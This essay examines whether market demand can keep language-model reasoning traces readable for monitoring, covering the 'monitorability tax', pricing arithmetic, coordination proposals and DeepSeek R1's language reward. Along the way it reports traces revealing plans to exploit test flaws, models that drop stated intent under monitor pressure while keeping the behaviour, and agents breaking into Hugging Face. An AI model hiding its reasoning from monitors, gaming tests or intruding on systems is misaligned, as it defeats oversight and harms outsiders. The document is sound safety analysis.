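# Commercial incentives that could keep language-model reasoning readable

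## What readable reasoning is, and who reads it

A large language model generates text one small piece at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers a question. These steps are called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and other developers soon followed.

Developers built reasoning models because reasoning before answering raises accuracy. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, with one attempt at each, against 12 percent for the earlier GPT-4o. People could also usually follow the reasoning traces. A user can check a readable trace for mistakes, and a developer can run an automated monitor over it to look for signs of misbehaviour.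 But this readability was a side effect, and some ways of making the models cheaper or more capable would make the traces harder to follow or eliminate them. One hope is that enough people will pay for readable reasoning that developers keep providing it.

### How a model writes a trace

A token is the unit of text a model processes, typically a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Developers charge by the token, but how text is split into tokens varies among them. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, the same content can take roughly 30 percent more tokens on the company's newer models than on its older ones.

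To produce one token, the model passes all the text so far through a fixed stack of layers, which outputs the next token at the top. The model adds that token to the text and starts again from the bottom. Within a single pass, information moves only upwards. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain that in a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a result from the upper layers can therefore get back to the lower ones only as written text. Any long enough chain of steps in which each depends on earlier ones has to pass through the reasoning trace, which serves as the model's working memory.

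In an example from *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, a model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It divides 1071 by 462 and writes down the remainder, 147. It then divides 462 by 147 and writes down the remainder, 21. Since 21 divides 147 exactly, the answer is 21. Each step after the first uses the number written down in the step before. A current model might manage a calculation this small without writing anything down, and Korbak and colleagues claim only that writing is necessary for tasks that take a lot of serial reasoning.

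Traces for real work are much longer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens per response. In its sample bill, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning tokens, which the customer pays for without seeing.

Reasoning traces are ordinary text. In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) examines the format of GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The model emits a marker that opens a scratch channel, writes its reasoning in the same kind of text as its answers, and then emits markers that close the scratch channel and open the one for the answer. Software around the model uses these markers to send the reasoning to a separate stream. The developer can therefore wait until the model has finished writing and then show or hide the trace by choosing where to send that stream.

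### What the training rewards

Models first learn to write from enormous quantities of human text, which leaves them with a strong tendency to reason in something like human language. But when developers later turn them into reasoning models using reinforcement learning on outcomes, they reward correct final answers, whatever the reasoning trace looks like.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Rules gave each attempt a reward with two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between the required markers. The training algorithm then scored each attempt against its group, as (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation, and made the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average attempts less likely.

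That reward doesn't depend on readability, so a trace in clear English scores the same as one that mixes two languages if both end in the right number. The algorithm also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which keeps the text near ordinary prose. However, DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so small drifts could add up. During training, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same passage. For the successor model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language.

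Most reasoning models write more readable traces than R1-Zero did. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade the traces of five reasoning models on hard benchmark problems. Average legibility ranged from about 97 to nearly 100 percent, but they graded only traces that led to correct answers, which leaves out cases where a model got confused. More recent evidence suggests that some traces are harder to read. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) point to an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents that set plain-language "translations" beside extracts from the agents' traces, presumably because readers would not have understood the originals.

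### Readable, visible, faithful, monitorable

Debates about reasoning traces tend to run four properties together, and an incentive that supports one of them may do nothing for the others.

A reasoning trace is *readable* if a competent person can follow it without a translation. Emmons and colleagues grade readability on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means the text is gibberish or in a language other than the questioner's, and 4 means it is easy to follow throughout. A trace can score well even if its reasoning is muddled or wrong. They grade completeness separately, because a trace in an unfamiliar language can still contain every necessary step.

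Reasoning is *visible* if the customer sees the trace itself, rather than a summary or nothing. Visibility depends only on whether the trace is disclosed.

A reasoning trace is *faithful* if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe several ways a trace can be unfaithful. The model may reach an answer first and write the justification afterwards. Writing the tokens may give the network the extra processing it needs, while the words have little to do with that processing. Or the wording may carry a hidden code. Nobody can yet read a network's internals well enough to check faithfulness directly, so researchers use indirect tests, such as planting a hint in the question and checking whether the trace mentions that the model used it.

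A reasoning trace is *monitorable* if an overseer can use it to predict or detect properties of the model's behaviour that matter. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as depending on both the model and the monitor, so the same trace can be monitorable for a strong monitor but not for a weak one.

A monitor can misjudge reasoning even when it is readable. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three language models to grade analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. The jurors had the code, the full trace, the final answer and a reference answer. On one model's analyses, they picked the right grade 42 percent of the time, while always guessing the most common grade would have been right 53 percent of the time. Two human experts with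 the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the text did contain usable information that the jury failed to use.

Monitoring can also work when there is no written reasoning to read. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compared models that write out their reasoning steps with models that keep them as internal vectors of numbers. The models that used vectors were not necessarily harder to monitor, though the result varied with the task and the monitor.

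Four cases show how the properties combine.

| Case | Readable? | Visible? | Faithful? | Monitorable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | Yes, by the company's account | No, customers get a summary | The company assumes so | By the company only |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Poorly, with mixed languages | Yes, anyone can download and run the model | Unknown; clumsy wording settles nothing | Perhaps, with a translator or a capable monitor |
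| A trace that omits the hint behind the answer | Yes | Could be either | No | Not for use of the hint, perhaps for other behaviour |
| Claude's reasoning summaries | The summary is; the customer cannot tell about the trace | No | Doubtful twice over: summary to trace, trace to computation | By the company; customers have only what survives the summary |

The last row describes what many paying customers now get. Anthropic's programming interface has no setting that returns a Claude model's raw trace. A different model writes a summary, the customer pays for the tokens of the full trace, and the newer models return the summary only if the customer asks for it. Li and colleagues warn that summarizing can remove hedging, backtracking and self-correction, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A clear summary is also weak evidence that the trace is readable. If the summarizing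 model can make sense of a trace that is hard to read, the customer won't know it was hard to read, and customers' preference for clear explanations will give the developer little incentive to keep the trace readable.

### Who might pay for it

Casual chatbot users are the largest group of potential readers and probably the least demanding. Someone who wants to know roughly how the model reached a restaurant recommendation or a homework answer has little use for thousands of tokens of false starts.

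Business customers have more at stake, since they may have to account for a model's output to their clients or a regulator. When o1 came out, the article *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* suggested that hidden reasoning might make the model's strong performance less valuable in some applications.

Outside programmers who build products on a developer's model want to know why a prompt failed. Willison, one of these programmers, was openly unhappy in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* about the decision to hide the traces. Anthropic partly acknowledges this need in its documentation, which says that on older Claude models the first few lines of each reasoning summary are more detailed, and that this is particularly helpful for refining prompts. With Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, summarization begins at the first token.

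The developer's own engineers can read the raw trace regardless of what the customer sees. Korbak and colleagues report that such readers have found explicit plans to exploit flaws in tests, as well as evidence of faults in the tests themselves, such as bugs in the software around the model.

Developers can also use the text to train other models. DeepSeek used R1's output to train smaller models of its own, but a rival could also train on a developer's traces, which is one reason companies guard them. Outside evaluators read traces too. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, received raw traces from several developers under agreed terms for a pilot risk assessment. Such evaluators are not customers, so their interest in traces affects developers more through reputation or regulation than through revenue.

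A developer may have reason to keep traces readable for its own use but no reason to show them to others. With o1, OpenAI wanted a legible trace for its own monitoring but withheld it from users, citing competitive advantage among other reasons. Making traces public can even make them less useful for monitoring. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend that developers make traces visible, because a public trace creates legal and reputational pressure to train it to look safe, and a trace trained that way may no longer show what a monitor needs to see. Demand from users, business customers and outside programmers therefore supports readable traces only to the extent that a summary will not satisfy them, while the developer's own engineers can use readable traces without any disclosure.

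### Three meanings of "monitorability tax"

What these parties would pay has to be weighed against the cost of keeping reasoning readable. Researchers use the term "monitorability tax" for three different costs of this kind.

In work by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI in 2025, the tax is what a developer gives up by not training on the trace, which might include better-behaved models. A developer who finds a bad plan in a trace could penalize such text in training, but the model might then stop stating the intention and keep the behaviour. Baker's results suggest that using a trace monitor as a training reward makes the model harder to monitor, according to Tomek Korbak's summary in the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends against training on the trace, all else equal, in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*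 (2026). DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language doesn't fit this advice neatly, because it trains on the trace to make it readable.

OpenAI's December 2025 study of monitorability uses the phrase "monitorability tax" for the extra computation needed to run a model that is easier to monitor. A larger model does more work inside the network for each token, which leaves less of its reasoning in the text. The researchers trained a family of models of different sizes and found that a smaller model, set to reason at greater length, could come close to the capability of a larger one on a low reasoning setting while being easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computation per answer, and the study also applies the word "tax" to the small loss of capability that can come with choosing it. The evidence is thin so far because the researchers trained each model only once and did not compare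 waiting times.

In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo treat the tax mainly as the efficiency a developer gives up by not adopting opaque designs, in which the model no longer reasons in human language. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) addresses the same trade-off and asks companies to publish evidence on how their designs affect it.

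Extra computation shows up on a bill, so a seller could in principle charge a customer for it, whereas restraint in training isn't billed. Forgone efficiency puts a developer at little disadvantage in the market until a competitor gets an opaque design to work, and then the disadvantage grows with the competitor's lead. Any estimate of how large it might become is guesswork. The post *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, by someone who co-wrote the policy report, describes an informal poll of technically minded people in AI safety. Their median guess was that reasoning outside text would bring a tenfold efficiency gain by the time AI reaches human-level generality, though the guesses varied enormously. The writer's own hunch was that a penalty of more than about threefold might be enough for opaque designs to win.

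## The argument that markets will keep reasoning readable

The clearest early statement of the argument that markets will keep reasoning readable is a comment by a user called nostalgebraist on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. It appeared in the thread *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, which discussed work by Baker and colleagues on penalizing bad plans in reasoning traces, published by OpenAI in March 2025. In the comment, nostalgebraist describes having just switched from OpenAI's o3-mini to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Claude's visible trace made it easier to see why a prompt was failing.

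The monitorability tax may show up as lower benchmark scores. But a benchmark tests the model on its own, whereas a customer works with it over many attempts and rewrites the instructions when something goes wrong, which is faster if the customer can see the problem. The model with the lower score may therefore get more work done, and nostalgebraist suggested that the tax could be a surplus.

The comment was a reply to another participant, who had given two reasons to expect reasoning to stay readable. The first was that developers and users both want to understand it, and that companies buying a model should prefer true reasoning that sounds bad to false reasoning that sounds good. The second, more technical reason was that models learn mostly from human language and can learn from each other's traces only if they share a medium. nostalgebraist supported the first reason with a real example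 of a customer who had switched suppliers over a visible trace.

It takes several more steps to get from one customer to a whole market. Markets will keep reasoning readable only if all of the following hold:

1. Some customers get value from readable reasoning.
2. They need the trace itself, and a summary will not do.
3. The seller can turn that value into revenue.
4. The revenue exceeds what the seller would gain from opaque reasoning.

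### Where the argument could fail

There may not be many customers like nostalgebraist. The participant who had raised the two reasons for optimism worried that people who debug with traces might be only 1 percent of users, in which case large developers would ignore them. That number was a guess, and it is a share of users, while sellers care about spending. A programmer whose product calls a model a million times a day is worth more to the seller than thousands of people asking for recipes. But programmers mostly read traces while they are building a product. Once it is running, it can generate millions of traces that nobody opens, and the programmer has less reason to pay extra for those.

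Even customers who want to understand the reasoning may accept a summary. In early 2025 a dissatisfied OpenAI customer could move to a Claude model with a visible trace, but Anthropic now provides summaries too. Developers withhold full traces partly because they fear rivals will train on them. Davies and Bearman also mention that traces sometimes contain dangerous information missing from the final answer. Customer demand for fuller traces is unlikely to remove either reason.

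Customers have other substitutes for the trace. Nostalgebraist conceded that a setting for the length of the reasoning would have been enough in the case that prompted the comment, although someone would have had to guess that length was the problem. With older models that did not reason before answering, a programmer could ask for an answer in a fixed structure, with one entry for each step and a list of what to consider at that step. This works less well with reasoning models, because they have already done their reasoning by the time they reach the structured part. The customer pays for the same reasoning twice and has little control over the first round. These substitutes are imperfect, but a seller only needs them to be good enough to keep most customers.

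Turning the value into revenue is harder still, because a customer who can see a trace can tell whether it is readable, but not whether it is faithful. *On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* describes an indirect test, in which the tester inserts mistakes into a trace or deletes steps from it, then lets the model continue. If the model still reaches the right answer, it may not have been relying on the text. A customer who gets only a summary cannot run this test. Customers cannot rely on published results either, since Davies and Bearman found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests and that developers measure faithfulness differently. A seller that spends money on faithful reasoning will struggle to charge for it when a rival's reasoning is just as readable.

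Customers might even reward reasoning for the wrong qualities. The *Thinkish* essay describes a hypothetical company that shows users summaries of the reasoning and asks which of two responses they prefer. Users like confidence and clarity, and may be unsettled to see a model consider an unethical option before rejecting it. If the company then trains on their ratings, it selects for reasoning that looks reassuring.

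A reasoning trace may not reflect everything that happened inside the network, but this matters less for debugging than for assurance. If a trace suggests that the model misread an instruction, the programmer can rewrite the instruction and see whether the answer improves. If it does, the trace was useful even if it was incomplete. A bank that wants to know whether the model had an improper reason for an answer has no such check. The market argument is therefore stronger when it relies on demand from people who debug the model than on demand from people who want to trust it.

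Finally, the savings from opaque reasoning may grow. Every reasoning token takes computation and makes the user wait, so a model that reaches the same answer with less text is cheaper to run. The *Thinkish* essay compares this pressure with the way human languages change. Speakers shorten and slur their words, but only as far as listeners can still understand them. That limit doesn't apply to a reasoning trace when training rewards only correct answers, because nobody has to understand the trace.

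According to the market argument, paying customers can take the listener's place in keeping reasoning readable. The recent history of OpenAI's models offers little support for this. The essay describes traces from o3, a 2025 model, as nearly unreadable in places and those from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 as progressively more legible, which it takes as a sign that OpenAI deliberately corrected the problem. OpenAI did not show customers the raw traces of these models, so if it did correct them, its own needs are a more likely reason than customers' complaints. More legible traces also did not ensure that the models wrote out their reasoning. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI researchers compared models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra and found that the newer ones could increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps in detail. The researchers attributed the loss of transparency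 partly to the models' design and training, and to efforts to save computation.

### How many customers would have to leave

An example with invented figures shows how the savings and the lost sales compare. Suppose a developer sells a task for $1 and spends 50 cents on computation, which leaves a profit of 50 cents. If an opaque version of the model did the task just as well with 30 percent less computation, the cost would fall to 35 cents and the profit would rise to 65 cents.

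Some customers leave when the developer switches. If their share is L, the developer now earns 65 × (1 − L) cents for every task it used to sell. It loses by switching only if this is less than 50 cents, which means that L has to be more than 15/65, or about 23 percent. If opacity saves only 2 percent of the computation, the profit rises to 51 cents, and the switch loses money once more than 1/51 of the customers leave, or about 2 percent. In general:

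break-even share = saving per task ÷ (old profit per task + saving per task)

The table also includes threefold and tenfold efficiency gains, the two figures from the post about the informal poll. The last column gives the price at which an opaque rival could earn the same 50 cents per task as the readable seller.

| Computation saved | Cost per task | Profit per task at $1 | Break-even loss of customers | Price at which an opaque rival earns 50 cents |
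|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 49 cents | 51 cents | 2 percent | 99 cents |
| 30 percent | 35 cents | 65 cents | 23 percent | 85 cents |
| 67 percent (threefold gain) | 17 cents | 83 cents | 40 percent | 67 cents |
| 90 percent (tenfold gain) | 5 cents | 95 cents | 47 percent | 55 cents |

As long as the price stays at $1, even a tenfold gain would not make up for losing half the customers, because the developer cannot save more than the 50 cents it spends per task. But a rival with a tenfold gain could charge 55 cents. A readable seller that still needed $1 would then keep only customers who valued readability at 45 cents or more per task, almost as much as the price of the opaque version.

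The result also depends on how much the departing users buy. If the 1 percent of users who read traces buy 1 percent of the tasks, a saving of just over 1 percent of computation makes the switch profitable, but if they buy a quarter of the tasks, even a 30 percent saving is not enough. Thin profit margins strengthen the incentive to switch. If computation cost 80 cents of every dollar, a 30 percent saving would more than double the profit, and the developer could lose over half its customers without earning less than before.

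This argument assumes that unhappy customers can go elsewhere. If every leading developer has switched to unreadable reasoning, a customer who wants a readable trace has to accept a weaker model or stay. The first developer to switch therefore faces the greatest risk of losing customers.

### Selling both kinds of model

A developer can sell both a readable model and an opaque one. Suppose 10 out of every 100 tasks come from customers who insist on readable reasoning, and that opacity saves 30 percent. With only the readable model, the developer earns $50 on every 100 tasks. With only the opaque model, it loses those 10 tasks and earns $58.50 on the other 90. With both, it earns $63.50, minus the cost of training, testing and running a second model. It will keep the readable model if that extra cost is below $5 per 100 tasks. The limit is somewhat higher if it can charge more to the customers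 who insist on readability.

So selling both models protects readable reasoning when demand for it is small, but can reduce it when demand is large. If customers who insist on readable reasoning account for 30 of the 100 tasks, a developer limited to one product would sell the readable model, because it earns $50 and the opaque one earns $45.50. A developer that sells both earns $60.50 before the extra cost, and 70 of the 100 tasks move to the opaque model.

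The cost of the second product depends on where the saving comes from. If it comes from shorter reasoning, the developer may only need to change a setting on the same model. OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer can nearly match a larger one, which suggests that a developer could also offer a more monitorable option using models it already has. If the saving comes from a different network design, the developer has to train a second model, and the readable one could fall behind if most of the research goes into the other.

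Safety depends on who buys readable models as well as on how much revenue those models bring in. The customers who pay extra for readable reasoning are likely to be those who already planned to check it, while careless customers take the cheaper, opaque model. A readable niche product does little for people harmed when other customers run tasks on the opaque model.

### The claim that readable reasoning will outlast its usefulness

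In the same comment, nostalgebraist also argued that readable traces could outlast their value to customers. A user can improve a model's reasoning only while the user notices things the model has missed, so once a model is far more capable than any human, reading its trace will no longer help the customer get better results. But by then readable traces may have become standard practice. If readable models are the most useful ones until that point, developers will have no reason to abandon the practice, and they will probably recognize the point only in hindsight. The first strongly superhuman model would then still have a readable trace, and people would get at least one chance to monitor such a model before any opaque model of comparable ability existed.

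This is an argument from path dependence, in which an earlier choice persists after the reason for it has gone. It offers only one chance, and even that depends on developers having no good reason to change course earlier. Cost could be such a reason. The developer in the worked example switches as soon as the savings outweigh the lost sales, which can happen while many customers still find traces useful. For readability to be inherited, the revenue from it must exceed the savings from switching at every leading developer for the whole period.

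The surplus is also likely to disappear from some tasks before others. People may still be able to tell a model what their own company wants years after they can no longer improve its reasoning about competition mathematics. A seller could make reasoning opaque for one kind of task at a time, starting with those where customers have the least to add.

Developers can also keep reasoning traces in their models while the traces become less informative. GPT-6 Astra, an early test, still writes a trace, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI disclosed that the model is substantially less monitorable and can do many more tasks without a trace. Kahn (2026) reports in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* that OpenAI's chief scientist says the company is committed to keeping the trace interpretable.

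It is also unclear how hard it would be to train a model to stop reasoning in readable steps. In the LessWrong thread, one participant compared reasoning models to a child who has learned to do sums by counting aloud on its fingers, to show that the visible steps are real reasoning. But the same participant added that the child would need only a little more training to do the sums silently. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* casts doubt on this. Models learn to reason from human text, and it argues that developers cannot yet train one to work through an entire hard problem internally. If so, readable reasoning may persist for a while for technical reasons, even where customers no longer pay for it.

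### Kokotajlo's alternative: an industry norm

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed in the thread that there was reason for optimism, but he expected more from developers than from customers. He thought that people who acted soon could establish an industry standard under which developers would not train traces to look good and would show them to users with a few legitimate exceptions. He thought the standard might last for months or even years, possibly until around the time of human-level AI. When the participant who had worried about the 1 percent suggested teaching more users to read traces, the reply was that shifting consumers as a whole did not seem tractable, and that running follow-up experiments and persuading people inside the companies would be more valuable.

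A norm avoids some of the weaknesses of the market argument. Its supporters have to convince the fairly small number of people who decide how to train leading models, and it doesn't depend on customers seeing the trace or being able to tell whether it is faithful. Some of the persuasion has since happened, as two non-binding texts show. The July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues urges developers to consider monitorability in training and design decisions. Kokotajlo wrote it with a group that included OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum called for standard monitorability evaluations, with developers reporting the results in the documents they publish about each model.

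Kokotajlo doubted that the companies would keep reasoning readable under competitive pressure. He expected researchers to discover within a few years that training with much more reinforcement learning turns reasoning traces into an efficient but alien language, and that models perform better when some of their reasoning happens outside text. Executives would then have to give up readable reasoning or fall behind, unless they coordinated with each other and with governments. He predicted that most or all of them would give it up.

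### Why no developer wants to pay alone

Readable reasoning can protect people who neither buy nor sell the model. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Davies and Bearman report that, according to OpenAI, its system for monitoring traces would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. Much of the benefit would have gone to Hugging Face, though OpenAI also had reasons to want the attack stopped, including its reputation. A developer that weighs only its own losses will spend less on monitoring than the total harm would justify.

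In the same invented example, suppose that each opaque task adds 20 cents of expected harm to outsiders because monitors miss some dangerous behaviour. Switching to opaque reasoning saves the developer 15 cents of computation per task, so society as a whole is 5 cents worse off. The developer will still switch as long as fewer than 23 percent of its customers leave.

Competition makes it harder for developers to keep reasoning readable. Two developers might both sell readable reasoning at $1 per task, for a profit of 50 cents. If one switches to an opaque model and cuts its price to 95 cents, its profit rises to 60 cents per task. The other loses customers and switches too. If they keep undercutting each other until the price reaches 85 cents, each is back to a profit of 50 cents. Customers save 15 cents per task, while outsiders bear 20 cents of expected harm. Neither developer could have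 prevented this by staying readable, because its rival would have taken its customers.

Davies and Bearman think most leading American developers are in roughly this position. These developers appear to regard monitorability as important, but each may hesitate to preserve it without assurance that the others will too. If they all published comparable measurements, each could see whether the others were preserving monitorability, and a decline would hurt a developer's reputation. But reputation may not be enough, since OpenAI released Astra despite considerable scrutiny of its decline in monitorability. In Mint's *Caution*, a columnist argued that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had started a race towards models that are cheaper and more powerful because less of their reasoning is in human language.

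### Three ways to coordinate

Delaney and colleagues propose three ways to coordinate developers to preserve monitorable reasoning: voluntary commitments, domestic policy and international agreements. The choice among them depends on how the monitorability tax compares with the benefit to society.

If the tax is low, developers could agree to keep their models' reasoning monitorable. None of them gives up much, so none has a strong reason to cheat. As the tax rises, breaking the agreement becomes more profitable, and a government may have to step in. It could require every sufficiently advanced model in its jurisdiction to have a monitorable trace. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* adds that governments could refuse to buy models that fall below some level of monitorability. This would strengthen the market argument directly by adding a large customer that demands monitorability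 and has the resources to check for it.

Domestic rules might push development abroad or leave a country's industry behind. An international agreement would then be necessary. The post describes this as difficult but possible if the United States and China both decide that monitoring reasoning is important for safety.

If the efficiency gain is large enough, the tax may exceed the benefit of keeping the reasoning readable. In the worked example, a tenfold gain would save 45 cents per task, more than the 20 cents of expected harm, so readable reasoning would no longer be worth its cost. Nobody knows the real savings or the real expected harm, and a serious failure of control could do far more harm than a per-task price suggests.

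Each of these mechanisms needs a way to check compliance, because an outsider who sees only a model's answers cannot tell how much of the reasoning took place in text. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments build ways to verify compliance now, whatever the tax turns out to be. Davies and Bearman would give qualified outsiders access to raw traces and to the relevant details of a model's design. This access carries risks for the developer, and Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic's warning that information about model designs could easily leak by accident.

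By late 2026, developers were asking for common rules, mostly about the pace and limits of AI development. Pachocki's proposal came closest to addressing monitorability. He suggested that developers commit to common limits on capability until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone (*OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026). OpenAI also asked for common standards so that companies that take longer over testing and security do not lose out to faster rivals. It said that its pause in training and evaluation that September had hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

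Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and argued that only a law could ensure that every developer complied. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's repost of an Axios article, also reports that David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, replied by calling Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and makers of small custom models cannot. The leading developers had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but according to the article, there were no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei first called for oversight.

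Coordination could also backfire if it did not last. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* describes how developers might avoid opaque designs for a few years and then abandon the agreement all at once. They would apply large stocks of computing power to designs they had barely tried, and capabilities could jump dangerously. But the extra years would give researchers time to study models whose reasoning they could still partly read, and to use those models for safety research. The writer leaned towards preserving readable reasoning but remained undecided.

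## DeepSeek's choice to pay for reasoning in one language

In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek accepted slightly lower performance to make its model's reasoning easier for people to read. Its stated reasons concerned users, not safety, so the case offers some evidence on whether commercial motives can keep reasoning readable. DeepSeek also published enough about the training for readers to estimate roughly how much performance it gave up.

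### How DeepSeek made R1 readable

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason through reinforcement learning alone, skipping the usual first stage of training a model to imitate worked examples. Guo, Yang and colleagues explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, that DeepSeek suspected human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. R1-Zero became a strong reasoner, but its traces mixed languages, probably because the base model had learned mostly from English and Chinese text.

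DeepSeek started R1's training with a few thousand readable examples. According to the paper's supplement, R1-Zero generated several traces for each question, and the team kept those that reached the right answer in a readable format, filtering out repetition and mixed languages. Another DeepSeek model then polished the reasoning, with an instruction to translate it into the language of the question. Human annotators also rewrote some traces in a more conversational style. A language model rewrote others using the annotators' versions as examples, and people checked the results.

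DeepSeek trained R1 to imitate these examples before starting reinforcement learning. The first round included a reward for staying in one language. DeepSeek used the resulting model to write a much larger training set of about 600,000 reasoning samples, and threw out traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It added about 200,000 samples of other kinds, such as writing and factual questions. It then trained on the whole set and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that again rewarded consistent language.

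### The language-consistency reward

The reward is the share of words in the trace that belong to the target language:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

If 180 of a trace's 200 words are in the target language, the reward is 180 ÷ 200 = 0.9.

DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward. On a mathematics problem, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Correctness still counts for more, since a correct attempt with half its words in the wrong language gets 1.5 from these two parts, while a wrong attempt written entirely in the right language gets 1.

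But the language reward can have a large effect, because the training algorithm scores each attempt relative to the others on the same question. Suppose all 16 attempts at an easy question are correct, and half earn 1 for language while the other half earn 0.9. Adding 1 for a correct answer gives total rewards of 2 and 1.9, with a mean of 1.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The consistent attempts therefore score (2 − 1.95) ÷ 0.05 = 1, and the others score −1. The scores would be the same if every attempt used a single language but only half were correct. Once a model reliably answers a kind of question correctly, a few words in another language can affect its training as much as a wrong answer did before.

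The formula only counts words, so a confused trace in plain English gets a full score, and so does one in terse English shorthand that few people could follow. The reward doesn't measure faithfulness either.

### What readability cost

DeepSeek measured the effect of the reward by training a model with and without it. According to the supplement, the model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion. As training went on, the language consistency of the model's reasoning traces fell without the reward and held steady with it. Scores on the AIME mathematics exam were comparable, but scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, were slightly lower with the reward. DeepSeek accepted the lower coding score on the grounds that the reward matches human preferences and makes the output more readable.

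This result is weaker evidence that mixing languages helps R1 reason than later researchers have taken it to be. DeepSeek did not run the experiment on R1, and only one of the two scores fell. Any additional reward also takes some of the training signal away from correctness, so a score could drop slightly even if language mixing had no benefit.

Guo and colleagues also give benchmark scores for each stage of R1's development:

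| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after the readable examples | R1 after the first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese mathematics olympiad) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

The largest drop in mathematics scores came from training the model to imitate the readable examples, before DeepSeek added the language reward. The team attributes the drop to the small number of examples. Later training recovered most of the loss, and R1 finished ahead of R1-Zero on AIME and programming but behind it on the Chinese olympiad and the science questions. These gaps don't show how much readability alone hurt performance, because DeepSeek changed the data and the rewards at the same time.

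The financial cost was low. By the supplement's estimate, creating the data for the imitation stages took about $10,000 of computing time, out of $294,000 for training R1-Zero and R1 together. The estimate excludes the annotators' pay, but much of the data also served purposes other than readability, such as teaching the model to write and answer factual questions.

Training R1 to reason like a person may also have kept it from learning better ways to reason. DeepSeek acknowledged that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have potential beyond the limits of human habits of thought. If so, the performance lost to this kind of training could grow as models improve, and an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model in 2025 would not have detected it.

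### Does mixing languages help a model reason?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied models that switch between Chinese and English as they reason. They traced this language mixing to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. Forcing the models to stay in one language lowered accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, by 5.6 percentage points. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help or harm the reasoning. Using its predictions to guide the models raised accuracy by 2.92 points.

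*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* reports that the effect reversed on a set of questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, where reasoning only in Chinese beat unrestricted reasoning. The researchers attribute this to the models being better at these questions in Chinese than in English. If so, switching to English would mean reasoning in the weaker language.

Both comparisons used models that had already learned to mix languages. Blocking a switch forces such a model to produce text unlike what it wrote in training. Rewarding consistency throughout training lets the model adapt, so the 5.6 points may overstate how much a reward like DeepSeek's would lower performance.

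Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of languages, 15 in all, across 18 subjects in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*. They identified the language of each line in a trace and calculated the entropy of the mix, which is zero when every line is in the same language and rises as the lines spread over more languages. Models mixed languages most when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. They also mixed more on harder questions, and more in science and mathematics than in other subjects.

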